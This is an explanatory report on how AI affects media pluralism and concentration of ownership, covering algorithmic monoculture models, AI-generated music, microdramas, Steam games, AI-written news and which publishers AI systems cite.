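Dragomir divides the systems behind an AI answer into five layers: training data, models, compute, interfaces and alignment. He argues that training data, interfaces and alignment shape pluralism directly, because each can change which sources or viewpoints a person sees. Models and compute shape it indirectly, by determining who can build a rival system and how many products share the same model. He designed the layers for news and public information, but they also apply to films and games.

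A small studio in Kolkata might use a language model to help script an animated series about the Bengal famine of 1943. Historians disagree about how much to blame a poor harvest, wartime inflation and the British government.

Training data is what the model learned from. If it contains many British official records and few Bengali memoirs, the first draft may describe the famine as administrators saw it. Alignment is the further training and the rules that shape what a model will say, refuse, emphasise or treat as authoritative. A developer that wants its model to stay neutral on disputed subjects may unintentionally turn an accusation against the government into a sentence about a combination of factors. Interfaces are the products people use, such as search engines, chatbots and voice assistants. A streaming app may never recommend the series, and a viewer who asks a chatbot about the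 famine may get a summary that leaves out the Bengali sources again.

At the model layer, studios in Dhaka and London may use different writing apps that run on the same model, so their drafts could share the same slant. A Bengali university might want to train a model on local archives but be unable to afford the compute, meaning the chips, data centres and energy that AI needs. Only a few companies can supply compute at the largest scale.

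No media owner has given an order, and the studio's writers can still throw the draft away. Finding out how often they would requires data, which the framework does not provide. Dragomir planned data collection in seven countries but did not carry it out, so his study identifies where pluralism might be lost but does not show that it has been. The direct and background layers are also harder to separate in practice, because the company that builds a model usually chooses its training data and alignment too.

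### How a better shared system can leave everyone worse off

Critics of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, often compare it to planting a single crop that one disease could wipe out. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when the shared algorithm doesn't fail.

In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each employer ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The recruiters make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both employers the same list. The employers choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

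Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two employers may both choose the same algorithm even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it. The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each must still be better on average than the second candidate on the same ranking. Second, the employer that chooses second must do better when the first employer used a less accurate ranking.

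An example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Two film studios each buy one of three scripts. One script will be a hit and the other two will flop. Each studio's own script readers rank the hit first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. An AI system shared by both studios ranks it first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. Each flop is equally likely to rank above the other.

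If both studios use the AI, they buy the top two scripts on the same list, so one of them gets the hit 80% of the time. If both use their own readers, the first studio to buy gets the hit 50% of the time. When it misses, the second studio gets the hit 65% of the time, because its readers may have ranked the hit first (50%) or second behind the flop the first studio bought (half of 30%, or 15%). One of them therefore gets the hit 82.5% of the time (50% plus half of 65%).

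The table shows one studio's chance of getting the hit, before it knows who will buy first.

| | Rival uses its own readers | Rival uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Studio uses its own readers | 41.25% | 38% |
| Studio uses the AI | 47.5% | 40% |

Each studio is better off using the AI, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 40% chance, compared with 41.25% if neither did. The AI is better at picking a first choice, but two studios that share it rely on one judgment instead of two.

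The loss is small here, as it was in most of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. In one example with three candidates, the employers' combined result was about 4% worse. In another with three employers, each got about 0.551 from the algorithm and would have got 0.552 from its own recruiters. Under some other assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing an algorithm does no harm. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, every employer should use it.

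Raghavan has since argued that the danger is smaller than many critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that human decision-makers have many mistakes in common, so replacing them with one algorithm loses less independent judgement than it does in the model. They add that if employers can choose whether to share an algorithm, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach, and the gap is usually much smaller. A single system could also pool many separate rankings. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, pooling worked best, followed closely by separate rankings, while an ordinary shared ranking did somewhat worse. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise found no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it modelled.

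### From hiring to culture

Parts of the hiring model apply well to culture. Only one studio can buy the exclusive rights to a script, just as only one employer can hire a candidate for a full-time job. The doubt that people's mistakes are independent also applies, since executives who chase the same recent hits were never judging scripts very independently.

But any number of people can listen to the same song, and any number of filmmakers can ask a model for the same plot. An employer has to try someone else if its first choice has taken another job, while a streaming service can recommend its first choice to everybody and so may never find out whether a less familiar song was better.

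Hedden and Raghavan consider this failure to explore perhaps the best argument against monoculture. They simulated 1,000 people who choose, one after another, between two options of unknown quality. Each person picks the option with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a few unlucky early results can put people off the better option for good. If people are split into groups with separate records, another group may keep choosing it. In the long run, a shared record is more likely to leave society wrong about which option is better. Real platforms reduce the problem by testing unfamiliar items. People who have unusual tastes or like risk also help, because they try things that others ignore.

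The assumption that there is one correct ranking is the one that applies least well when moving from hiring to film. It is already a simplification for job candidates, and it is hard to defend for films. A system could predict average popularity perfectly and still pass over a film that a tenth of the audience would love.

### Prompts, competitors and open models

People who share a generative model may get similar work from it even when their prompts differ. This isn't obvious, because a model can write a crime story or a folk tale depending on the prompt, whereas a ranking algorithm gives everyone the same list. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, tested this with Scattergories, a word game in which players might have to name a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Six small language models answered 11 different prompts,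 some of which asked for answers that no one else would think of, at three settings for randomness. When a program sorted the resulting sets of answers into six groups by similarity, the groups matched the six models exactly, so changing the model made more difference than changing the prompt.

These were short answers to fairly simple prompts, and Raghavan accepts that detailed prompts or personal material could have a larger effect. Experiments on longer stories are a better test of whether shared models make creative work more alike.

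Competition gives producers a reason to avoid sameness even when they share a model. In Raghavan's simplest example, two producers can each make one of two kinds of work, which we can call a crime film worth 3 and a family saga worth 2. If both make the same kind, they split its value. A producer without competition would always make the crime film. With a competitor who makes one with probability *p*, a crime film is worth 3 − 1.5*p* on average and a saga is worth 1 + *p*. Neither producer has a reason to change when these are equal:

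3 − 1.5p = 1 + p, so p = 4/5

Each producer therefore makes a saga one time in five. Their combined result would be best if each did so two times in five, so competition produces some variety, but too little. On average, the market delivers work worth 3.6, which is only slightly below the best possible 3.8 and well above the 3 it would deliver if both always made crime films.

Producers can also gain by switching to a model their competitors don't use. In Raghavan's word game, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. But Phi-3.5 had a wider range of valid answers, and as the number of players grew, most of them did better by choosing it. A distinctive model can therefore find customers even if it is worse on average, as long as there are several suppliers to choose from.

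The number of suppliers depends on the medium. For text, the newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. In music, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, a ranking based on blind listening votes, covered 13 models from six suppliers in November 2026: Suno, Mureka, Google, ElevenLabs, MiniMax and Melodia. It leaves out Udio, and Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* includes other suppliers, such as StepAudio. Suno leads Mureka by 42 points, which on the usual scale for such scores means that listeners would prefer Suno's song over Mureka's about 56% of the time. Video has more suppliers, with ten developers on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in June 2026, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Kling, Google and OpenAI.

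These counts do not measure use. Six music suppliers could share the market equally, or one could have nearly all of it. Separate suppliers may also face the same political constraints. The Information found that, at one point, Chinese companies had made 14 of the top 20 text-to-video models, and those companies are all subject to the same censorship rules at home.

Open-weight models are another alternative. Anyone can download their parameters, the numbers learned in training, and run or alter the models without the developer's continuing permission. For text, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

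Open video models are also close behind closed ones. MiniMax released its H3 model in July 2026, and by August it ranked second in Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* for animating still images without sound. It scored about the same as Seedance 2.0, a leading closed model that ByteDance had released in March. For video made from text, H3's September score on Arena, another site that ranks models by votes, was 95% of the leading Google model's, which means viewers would prefer the Google video roughly 61% of the time. There are fewer open models to choose from than closed ones, since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* listed only three developers in November: MiniMax, Pika and Lightricks.

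The lag in music is harder to measure. The technical paper *ACE-Step 1.5* (2026), which introduced an open music model in February, describes a significant gap between open and closed systems. According to its project page, however, the new model scores higher than most commercial ones on common automatic measures. It does not appear in the blind vocal ranking, so the comparison with Suno remains unsettled. But a musician can adapt it to a personal style with just a few songs and run it on a home computer, where nobody can impose a monthly download limit.

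Open models thus weaken the claim that creators must depend on a few AI companies, at least for people with the skill to use them. They do much less to reduce dependence on the companies that control distribution. A film made with an open model still needs an audience, and many people will use whichever model is already in their app. ByteDance, for example, has added Seedance 2.0 to its video editor, CapCut, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

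### Where the views part

Evidence cannot settle Baker's precautionary case for dispersed ownership, but most of the remaining disagreement comes down to five questions that it could answer:

1. When more people make music, films and books with AI, do audiences spread out too? Waldfogel's work on digitization suggests that newcomers will win a real share of the audience. Bagdikian's followers expect large owners to keep most of it, and Dragomir's argument points to the apps that choose what to recommend.
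2. Do AI systems that answer questions about the news draw on a wider range of publishers than people would otherwise read, or a narrower one? A wider range would help small outlets even if a few companies owned the systems.
3. When media companies merged in the past, did variety fall, and did political slant follow the new owner or the audience? Compaine's argument points to the audience and Bagdikian's to the owner.
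4. Do people who share an AI model make more similar work than people who don't use one, and do better prompts or a choice of models remove the difference? If they do, owning a popular model gives a company less cultural power than its market share suggests.
5. Can a media owner or an AI developer change people's political opinions by slanting what they see, and does the effect last when they also hear other views? Without such an effect, concentration could still make culture duller, but it would be much less of a threat to elections.

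## Who makes AI-generated music, film and games, and how much of it is heard or watched

Deezer, a French streaming service, has scanned the tracks it receives for signs of AI since early 2025, which makes music a good medium for checking whether audiences spread across more creators when more people produce work with AI.

### Half of the deliveries, a sliver of the plays

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to an October company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days, these tracks make up more than half of all deliveries, a level they first passed in July, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026). But they account for only 1 to 3% of all plays.

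Even that overstates how much people listen to them. Deezer found that up to 85% of the plays of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Streaming services usually divide a pool of money in proportion to plays, so a fraudster can make money by uploading songs and having automated accounts play them. AI makes the fraud easier to hide, because the fraudster can generate thousands of songs and spread the plays among them so that none looks suspiciously popular. Deezer pays no royalties on plays that it identifies as manipulated.

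If 85% of the plays are fraudulent, the other 15% amount to between 0.15% and 0.45% of everything played on Deezer. Apple's figures are similar. ETtoday's *AI音樂量暴增但收聽不到0.5% Apple Music年底前強制標註AI生成內容* (2026) cites the Apple executive Oliver Schusser as saying that more than a third of the songs uploaded to Apple Music are entirely AI-generated but get less than 0.5% of listening. The agreement matters because Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits when the industry worries about AI fraud.

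New songs compete with everything recorded before them, so AI songs' share of plays can't be compared directly with their share of deliveries. Having half of deliveries but half a per cent of plays doesn't mean that AI songs do a hundred times worse than others. Suppose new songs get 20% of all plays and AI makes half of the new songs. If AI songs were as popular as the other new songs, they would get 10% of all plays. With 0.45%, they get one play for every 43 that go to the other new songs. That gap is still enormous, but stars account for much of it. Songs by unsigned newcomers would be a fairer comparison, and most of those get very few plays too.

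### How Deezer's policy affects its own figures

Deezer detects AI-generated music by the signatures that generators such as Suno, Udio and Riffusion leave in the audio. It can extend its detector to another generator if it has examples of that generator's output, and says it has made progress on detecting AI music without such examples. Because the detector analyses sound, it would presumably class Telisha Jones's songs as fully AI-generated even though she writes the lyrics.

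Deezer keeps AI tracks on the service with a label but leaves them out of its algorithmic recommendations and editors' playlists. By August 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million tracks in this way. It plans to add a switch before the end of the year that lets users remove AI tracks, albums and artists from their search results too. According to Belfiore, it also plans to delete tracks that are linked to fraud or that nobody has played for several months.

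Deezer users therefore hear an AI song mainly when they search for it, follow a link or have already saved it. The listening share of 1 to 3% reflects both Deezer's policy and its users' tastes, and Deezer's figures cannot separate the two. A service could measure the effect of such a policy by recommending AI songs normally to a random half of its users and hiding them from the rest. Spotify is not a neutral comparison, because it says it does not promote AI-generated music through its algorithms or playlists either.

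The detectors also miss some AI music. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) describes an internal report, obtained by *The Guardian*, from one of the three major record companies. The report found unlabeled AI tracks with millions of plays on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. A release by an AI act such as Sienna Rose could be labeled on one service but not on another. The report rated Deezer the most consistent, but Deezer admits that uploaders can evade its detector with tools that remove traces of AI. The true listening share could therefore be higher than the measured one, particularly if the uploaders who use these tools are the ones with popular songs.

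Tidal plans to go further than Deezer by removing and banning AI music from mid-December 2026. Such music made up more than 43% of its uploads over three months. The ban supports the view that power now lies in distribution, because people can make music with AI without a label's permission, but a single company can shut out almost half of the new tracks it receives by changing its policy.

### The AI song in your playlist

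Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that in October 2026, nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, so Deezer's recommendations cannot have put it there. In the accompanying Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had no such music in their playlists.

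One track is a low bar, though. Suppose every new subscriber had saved 1,000 songs and one song in 1,200 was AI-generated. The chance of having at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 1/1,200)^1,000 ≈ 57%

The finding is compatible with a listening share well below half a per cent, because the many people who have come across AI songs may each hear very few. People who switch to Deezer, which advertises its measures against AI music, may also be atypical listeners.

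In the survey, 80% of people wanted labels on AI music, and 60% of streaming users wanted to keep fully AI-generated songs out of the main charts. Fewer streaming users (41%) would filter the music out altogether, and 61% would listen at least once out of curiosity. Opinion also depended on how an artist uses AI. While 54% would find it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a whole track with little human involvement, 45% would accept AI for producing, mixing or mastering. The proportion of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year to 37%, compared with 61% in Brazil.

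Deezer often cites a blind test from its 2025 survey in which 97% of people could not tell two AI songs from one real one. This is less impressive than it looks because, if passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, seven out of eight people guessing at random would fail. Still, a 3% pass rate is no better than guessing, which suggests that many listeners object more to what they are told about a song's origins than to how it sounds.

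### Who controls the song generators

At least seven companies supply song generators. Deezer's figures do not show how many of its 90,000 daily tracks come from each, so we can't calculate a concentration index for the generators. Record companies have gained a good deal of influence over Suno and Udio, the two they sued.

Suno's product chief told *Rolling Stone* that the company had trained its licensed v6 models from scratch, though it used what it had learned from earlier work. He also said that Suno had no part in choosing the Warner songs, according to *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026). The two companies have not disclosed whether artists could opt out. If Warner chose the songs, a catalogue owner decided part of what the models would learn, and could in principle favour some genres or leave out its most valuable artists. Nothing in the public record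 suggests that Warner has done either.

Universal and Sony sued Suno again in Massachusetts on September 18, 2026, over more than 60,000 recordings, alleging that its v6 model still benefits from copied recordings. *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) puts Suno's possible damages at $9 billion, based on the statutory maximum of $150,000 per recording. The labels accuse Suno of "knowledge distillation", which means training a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned. They say the value of the copied recordings passed into Suno's old models, then into the songs those models generated, and from those songs into v6.

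The outcome will also affect Suno's competitors. If the labels win, a developer that trained on unlicensed music will not be able to fix the problem by licensing some new music and training a new model on that music and its old model's output. If Suno wins, companies that copied music early will keep an advantage that a newcomer who pays for all its training music cannot match. Suno has years of data from millions of users, who made much of their music with the models the labels are suing over.

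Suno defends its earlier training as "fair use", an American rule that permits some copying without permission. The labels counter that Suno's agreements with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe prove there was a market in which it could have bought licences. Suno has also lost a case in Munich to GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and publishers, but disagrees with the ruling.

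The American Federation of Musicians, a union, is suing Universal and two Warner labels, alleging that they licensed recordings to Suno and Udio without telling or paying the session musicians who played on them. The union's contract requires notice and negotiated pay when a label puts a recording to a "new use", and the union says training an AI model is one. The labels answer that the contract sets no rate for AI, so the matter belongs in contract negotiations, not in court. Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, notes that if the judge lets the case proceed, the labels may have to reveal the terms of their deals and which recordings they handed over.

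### Do licences favour large catalogues?

Owners of large catalogues have a clear advantage in bargaining. Universal and Sony can threaten a $9 billion claim, while a singer with 12 recordings could threaten $1.8 million at most and would have to pay lawyers to pursue a company with hundreds of millions in revenue. A developer also saves time by signing one contract for a large catalogue instead of thousands with individual musicians. If courts make licences compulsory, the extra cost will hurt small developers most and leave musicians fewer generators to choose from.

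But small owners can act together. GEMA's members beat Suno in Munich without each needing a huge catalogue, and Jason Isbell and other musicians have filed a class action against Suno. Believe mostly distributes music by independent artists and labels, so some of them may be able to take part in its agreement. Suno also launched v6 without licences from Universal or Sony. If its songs are good enough without their music, Suno doesn't need any single catalogue, and each owner has to worry that the others will sign first.

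Owners of large catalogues will most likely get more of the money and more say over the rules, but they won't be able to decide whether AI music exists. If the union's allegations are right, the musicians' case also suggests that the people who made the recordings might not earn more even if catalogue owners get a bigger share.

### Films and short dramas

Cheap production has gone furthest in Chinese microdramas, serials with very short episodes that people usually watch on their phones. About 128,000 came out in the first three months of 2026, and Chinese state media say AI made over 95% of them, up from almost none a year earlier. If each lasted 100 minutes, one person would need 24 years to watch them all nonstop. *Will AI kill the Asian entertainment industry, or reinvent it?* (Ang, 2026) cites a report that companies in Hangzhou can generate a 100-minute drama for less than 20,000 yuan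 (about $3,000).

That is $30 a minute, which seems to put a drama series within reach of almost anyone, though the companies involved are large. In Singapore, the producer Joel Boh spent about $6,300 on a four-minute AI-generated zombie film, or nearly $1,600 a minute. The two productions surely differ in quality, and the costs may not cover the same things, but the difference suggests that experience and scale still save a lot of money. Film studios are empty in Hengdian, a town known as China's Hollywood.

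Companies that supply AI video models often also own platforms for showing the videos. Kling, which claims 100 million users, belongs to the video app company Kuaishou, and ByteDance owns both the Seedance models and TikTok. A studio that makes a series with Seedance and releases it on TikTok depends on ByteDance for both production and distribution. In April, iQiyi, a Chinese streaming service similar to Netflix, announced that it would turn its app into a social platform for AI-generated video. Filmmakers can avoid this dependence, at least for production, by using open models, including one from Alibaba.

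The number of people who watch the 128,000 dramas is unknown. As in music, output could easily be a misleading guide to audience size, because a company that can make a drama for $3,000 can afford to release a hundred and hope that one succeeds. The number of titles also does not show whether thousands of small teams or a few dozen large studios made them.

Technology companies and Hollywood studios are forming closer ties. In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a $75 million "research partnership" with A24, the independent studio behind *Moonlight*. The Week's *Google* (2026), a round-up of press commentary, quotes IndieWire's Brian Welk, who finds this less worrying than Lionsgate's partnership with the video-model company Runway or Disney's stake in OpenAI, because A24 is not giving Google its films or characters. A24 says it wants to develop new tools and ways of working. Google will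 still learn how a respected studio makes films, and could use that knowledge in products it sells to others.

Nobody can say what proportion of American films use AI, because producers have reason to hide it. According to Deadline's Jake Kanter, they use it quietly to change dialogue and polish visual effects, and are "terrified" of a backlash. The director Eli Roth faced a backlash in August over *Ice Cream Man*, a horror film with an AI-generated animated segment. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a 22-year-old viewer who noticed in the cinema that the animation looked odd and found it off-putting. Such cases are evidence only of how people react to AI they notice. Audiences may not mind corrections they can't see, or they may object if they find out.

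*Dreams of Violets* is a better example for the optimists. The 75-minute drama by the Iranian-born brothers Ash and Pooya Koosha is about the killing of protesters in Iran in January 2026. The government had cut off communications, which made ordinary filming impossible, so the brothers used video models to make the film from news reports, photographs and eyewitness accounts. The Tribeca festival chose it for a world premiere in June, and Boykey Sidley (2026), in *Crossed Wires*, calls it the first fully AI-generated feature in a major festival's official programme. No studio owner could have stopped the film by refusing to pay for actors and sets. But it still needed Tribeca to choose it, and one selected film is weak evidence about the thousands that festivals did not choose.

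### Games on Steam

Since January 2024, Valve has required developers to disclose generative AI use on a game's page on Steam, its shop for PC games. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* records disclosures for 11.2% of games released in 2024, 20.1% in 2025 and 41.0% so far in 2026. In November 2026, 2,956 of a record 5,551 new games (53%) disclosed AI use, according to GameBusiness.jp's *Steam、11月の新作は5,500本以上で半数超がAI使用を開示* (2026).

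Steam's AI disclosures cover AI used anywhere in a game or its marketing, according to SteamDB's *AI Content Disclosed*, so a game with one AI-drawn advertisement counts the same as a game written entirely by AI. We Love It's *AI Disclosures* sorted over 18,000 of them by developers' stated use of AI. Two-dimensional images were the most common use, at 65.6%, followed by marketing art at 28.9%, music at 17.2% and translation at 17.0%. Only 2.2% mentioned AI that generates material while people play. Most of these games are therefore AI-assisted rather than fully AI-generated. Some developers who use AI probably do not disclose it, and others added the notice only after Valve rewrote its policy in January 2026.

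The most detailed sales figures come from *Three years of AI on Steam* by Sulka Haro, a games studio head who writes as fragwyz. He recorded all 53,597 games released on Steam between July 2023 and July 2026 and estimated sales by assuming 30 copies sold per review. By mid-2026, about 33% of new games disclosed AI use, but their share of estimated sales had ranged from 10 to 27% since late 2025. This implies that the average game with a disclosure sold between a quarter and three-quarters as many copies as the average game without one.

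AI's share of sales had been 3 to 6% in 2024. Haro attributes the rise since then to the growing number of games made with AI, rather than to greater success with players. When he compared games released in the same month, those with an AI disclosure were only about 55% as likely to reach 100 reviews, and that ratio had not improved in two years. GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games* is therefore too favorable to games with AI in concluding that they are just as likely to fail as games without it, although most games of both kinds do fail.

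It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from players avoiding AI. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam* reports an analysis in which games that disclosed AI use got about 53% fewer reviews than similar games by similarly experienced developers. Without adjusting for these similarities, the difference was slight. Kano (2026), in *Steamでは「AI使用開示作品」の売上が低い傾向あり*, raises the possibility that many of these games would have failed anyway. A developer with little money or time may both use AI and make a worse game, and adjusting for experience doesn't fully account for that. Haro's data fit this explanation. Among games that disclosed AI use, 35% of those that flopped had a disclosure of only one line of ten words or fewer, compared with 13% of the successful ones.

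Sales on Steam are extremely concentrated with or without AI. By Haro's estimate, the ten highest-earning games took about 62% of all revenue over the three years. Even if those ten had earned equal amounts, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for games would be at least:

10 × 6.2² ≈ 384

Dividing 10,000 by 384 gives 26, so revenue in this market of more than 53,000 games was as concentrated as if 26 games had shared it equally. If any company owned several of the hits, the effective number of owners was even lower. Haro's revenue estimates are rough, but only very large errors would change this conclusion.

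None of these databases records which companies' AI tools the developers used. Developers may well depend on fewer suppliers than the number of studios suggests, or on more than musicians do, since a game may combine images from one company's model, voices from another's and code from a third's.

### Getting noticed

The growing number of games has made Steam's decisions more important. Valve cancelled Steam's February 2027 Next Fest, an event where players try demos of forthcoming games, because a surge in submissions had delayed its reviews. Some independent developers called this a disaster, since the event was one of their few chances to attract attention. Two industry figures have discussed raising the fee to release a game 25-fold, to about ¥400,000. This would deter people who upload games in bulk, but also some of the poor amateurs whom cheaper production was supposed to help.

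Those with an audience can ask a high price for access to it. Vlad Korolev, whose company Gunzilla Games owns the magazine *Game Informer*, asked independent developers on X whether they would give up 5% of a game's future revenue and 5% of their company's shares for $500,000 worth of advertising and marketing. GameBusiness.jp found no such offer on the magazine's public advertising pages, so he may only have been testing the idea. If such deals became common, a developer who had avoided publishers by making a game cheaply would still end up with a part-owner, one that also owns a magazine that reviews games.

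Some newcomers do find players. Carless (2026), in *AI usage & Steam games*, cites data from the games platform Roblox, where the number of new games reaching at least 25 simultaneous players rose from around 2,000 a week in August to 7,885 in one week of November. He attributes the rise to "vibecoding", in which people describe a program and AI writes it. Twenty-five players is a tiny audience, but a more dispersed culture would start with many audiences of that size.

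Production is not becoming more concentrated in music, film or games, but having more producers does not necessarily spread control. A hobbyist who makes a song with Suno and puts it on Deezer must still work within Suno's download limits, and Deezer will not recommend her song to anyone. A game developer has more freedom with tools but also struggles to get noticed.

The table compares AI's share of output and audience by medium. The books are the Amazon e-books studied by Reimers and Waldfogel and by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

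| Medium | AI's share of output | AI's share of audience | Main suppliers of AI models | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Over a third of uploads on Apple Music; over half on Deezer on peak days | Under 0.5% of listening on Apple Music; 1–3% of plays on Deezer, mostly fraudulent in 2025 | At least seven; market shares unknown | Good on uploads; fair on listening, which platform policies reduce |
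| Chinese microdramas | Over 95% of titles in early 2026 | Unknown | Ten video developers in one ranking; market shares unknown | Poor: state media figures and no viewing data |
| Feature films and television | Unknown, as producers often hide it | Unknown | As for microdramas | Very poor: individual cases |
| PC games on Steam | 41% of releases in 2026; 53% in November | 10–27% of estimated sales, late 2025 to mid-2026 | Unknown | Good on disclosures, which include trivial uses; rough on sales |
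| E-books on Amazon | Over 60% of new titles contained AI text in late 2025 | About 20% of sales in a sample of self-published genre fiction, mid-2026 | Four main providers of closed text models, plus open ones | Good, though AI detectors make mistakes and the sales sample is narrow |

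## News written or summarised by AI, and which owners gain

Publishers use AI to write articles, while chatbots and search features use it to summarise what publishers have reported. A newspaper chain can therefore save money by writing with AI but lose readers to AI summaries of its own reporting.

### Articles written with AI

About one in eleven American newspaper articles contained AI-written text in the summer of 2025. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 newspapers. Pangram classed 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of AI and human writing.

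Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Pangram, but false alarms can explain very little of the result. When they tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody had ChatGPT, it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 articles, but it flagged about 17,000. In a sample, a rival detector, GPTZero, gave the same label to 98% of the articles Pangram labelled "human" but only 78% of those it labelled "AI", probably because the two treat articles that mix human and AI writing differently.

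The rate depends heavily on who owns the paper. Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, which own many small local papers, used AI in more than 15% of their articles. Hearst and Nash Holdings, through which Jeff Bezos owns the *Washington Post*, each used it in less than 1%. Advance Publications used it in 81% of its weather reports. Differences this large suggest that owners, not just individual reporters, decide how much AI a newsroom uses. They are not evidence that owners use AI to change a paper's politics.

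Readers seldom know when a news article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles flagged for AI use, from different newspapers, and found that only seven authors disclosed it. They also fact-checked 100 articles that the detector Pangram classed as AI-generated and found at least one false or invented claim in 41, compared with 5 of 100 human-written articles. Newspapers that rely on AI may also have fewer editors, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

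AI was much more common in articles in languages other than English (31%, against 8% in English), and most of these were in Spanish. The audit cannot show whether publishers are using cheap production to serve an audience they had neglected or are giving Spanish speakers less substantial coverage.

Estimates for the web as a whole vary more. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, put the share across all languages at about 24% in August. Both teams took their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and both used a free version of Pangram. But Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes, which can make a big difference. Suppose a detector catches half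 of all AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it flags 10% of pages, the true share *p* satisfies:

0.5p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.10, so p ≈ 18%

Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with very little text and weighted their sample differently, so error correction may not account for the whole gap.

Neither estimate measures what people read. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon, but on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites, such as Harvard and the *Financial Times*. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a count by the marketing firm Graphite, in which around half of newly published English-language articles have been mainly AI-written since early 2025. As with music, AI's share of what people publish is probably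 much larger than its share of the audience.

Some of these articles come from "AI content farms", sites that publish large amounts of AI text while looking like ordinary news outlets. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had found 3,006 by March, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding another 300 to 500 each month. Pangram flags a site, then NewsGuard's analysts check it to remove false positives. NewsGuard sells the resulting list to advertisers, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Its count also does not show how many people visit the sites.

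NewsGuard linked 358 of the sites to a single pro-Russian influence operation, Storm-1516, which designs them to look like local newspapers in America and Europe. Counting titles would therefore overstate the number of independent news sources.

### Whose reporting AI systems cite

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI answers draw on a wider or narrower range of publishers than people already read. Carragher and Carley identified the owners of 9,761 news outlets from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, and estimated each outlet's traffic with figures from the analytics company SimilarWeb. They then used each owner's share of visits to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each of 77 countries, treating all the outlets a state controls as having one owner.

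The median country had the equivalent of 4.5 equal-sized owners, or 5.8 among the 42 countries with the best data. Grouping outlets by owner raised the concentration index by 30% in the median country, so counting websites alone would miss a good deal of concentration.

A high index does not always mean an unhealthy press. The United Kingdom has 215 identified owners and scores 1,877, of which the BBC's 40% share contributes 1,600 (40²). Türkiye has only 26 identified owners but scores lower, at 1,360, even though Reporters Without Borders gives it 29 out of 100 for press freedom. The index counts a public broadcaster with a duty of impartiality like any other large owner, and it does not measure government pressure on private owners.

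Still, journalists in countries with more concentrated ownership report more pressure from owners. Carragher and Carley compared their index with a survey of journalists in 55 countries and found a modest correlation of 0.32, which held up after they allowed for national income, internet access and population. This supports Bagdikian's view of what happens inside newsrooms. The effect on audiences is less clear. People in countries with concentrated ownership got more of their news from less credible outlets, but the relationship was no longer significant once Carragher and Carley allowed for national income.

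The AI data come from Ahrefs, a marketing company that records which websites five AI systems cite when answering questions people often ask Google. For each country, the study compared the concentration of citations with the concentration of visits to the same outlets. A ratio above 1 means citations were more concentrated than visits. The last column of the table applies each system's ratio by owner to a country that starts with 5.8 effective owners.

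| AI system | Ratio by outlet | Ratio by owner | Countries with a ratio by owner above 1 | Effective owners among citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 | 47 of 53 | 3.3 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 | 39 of 54 | 4.4 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 | 42 of 54 | 4.4 |
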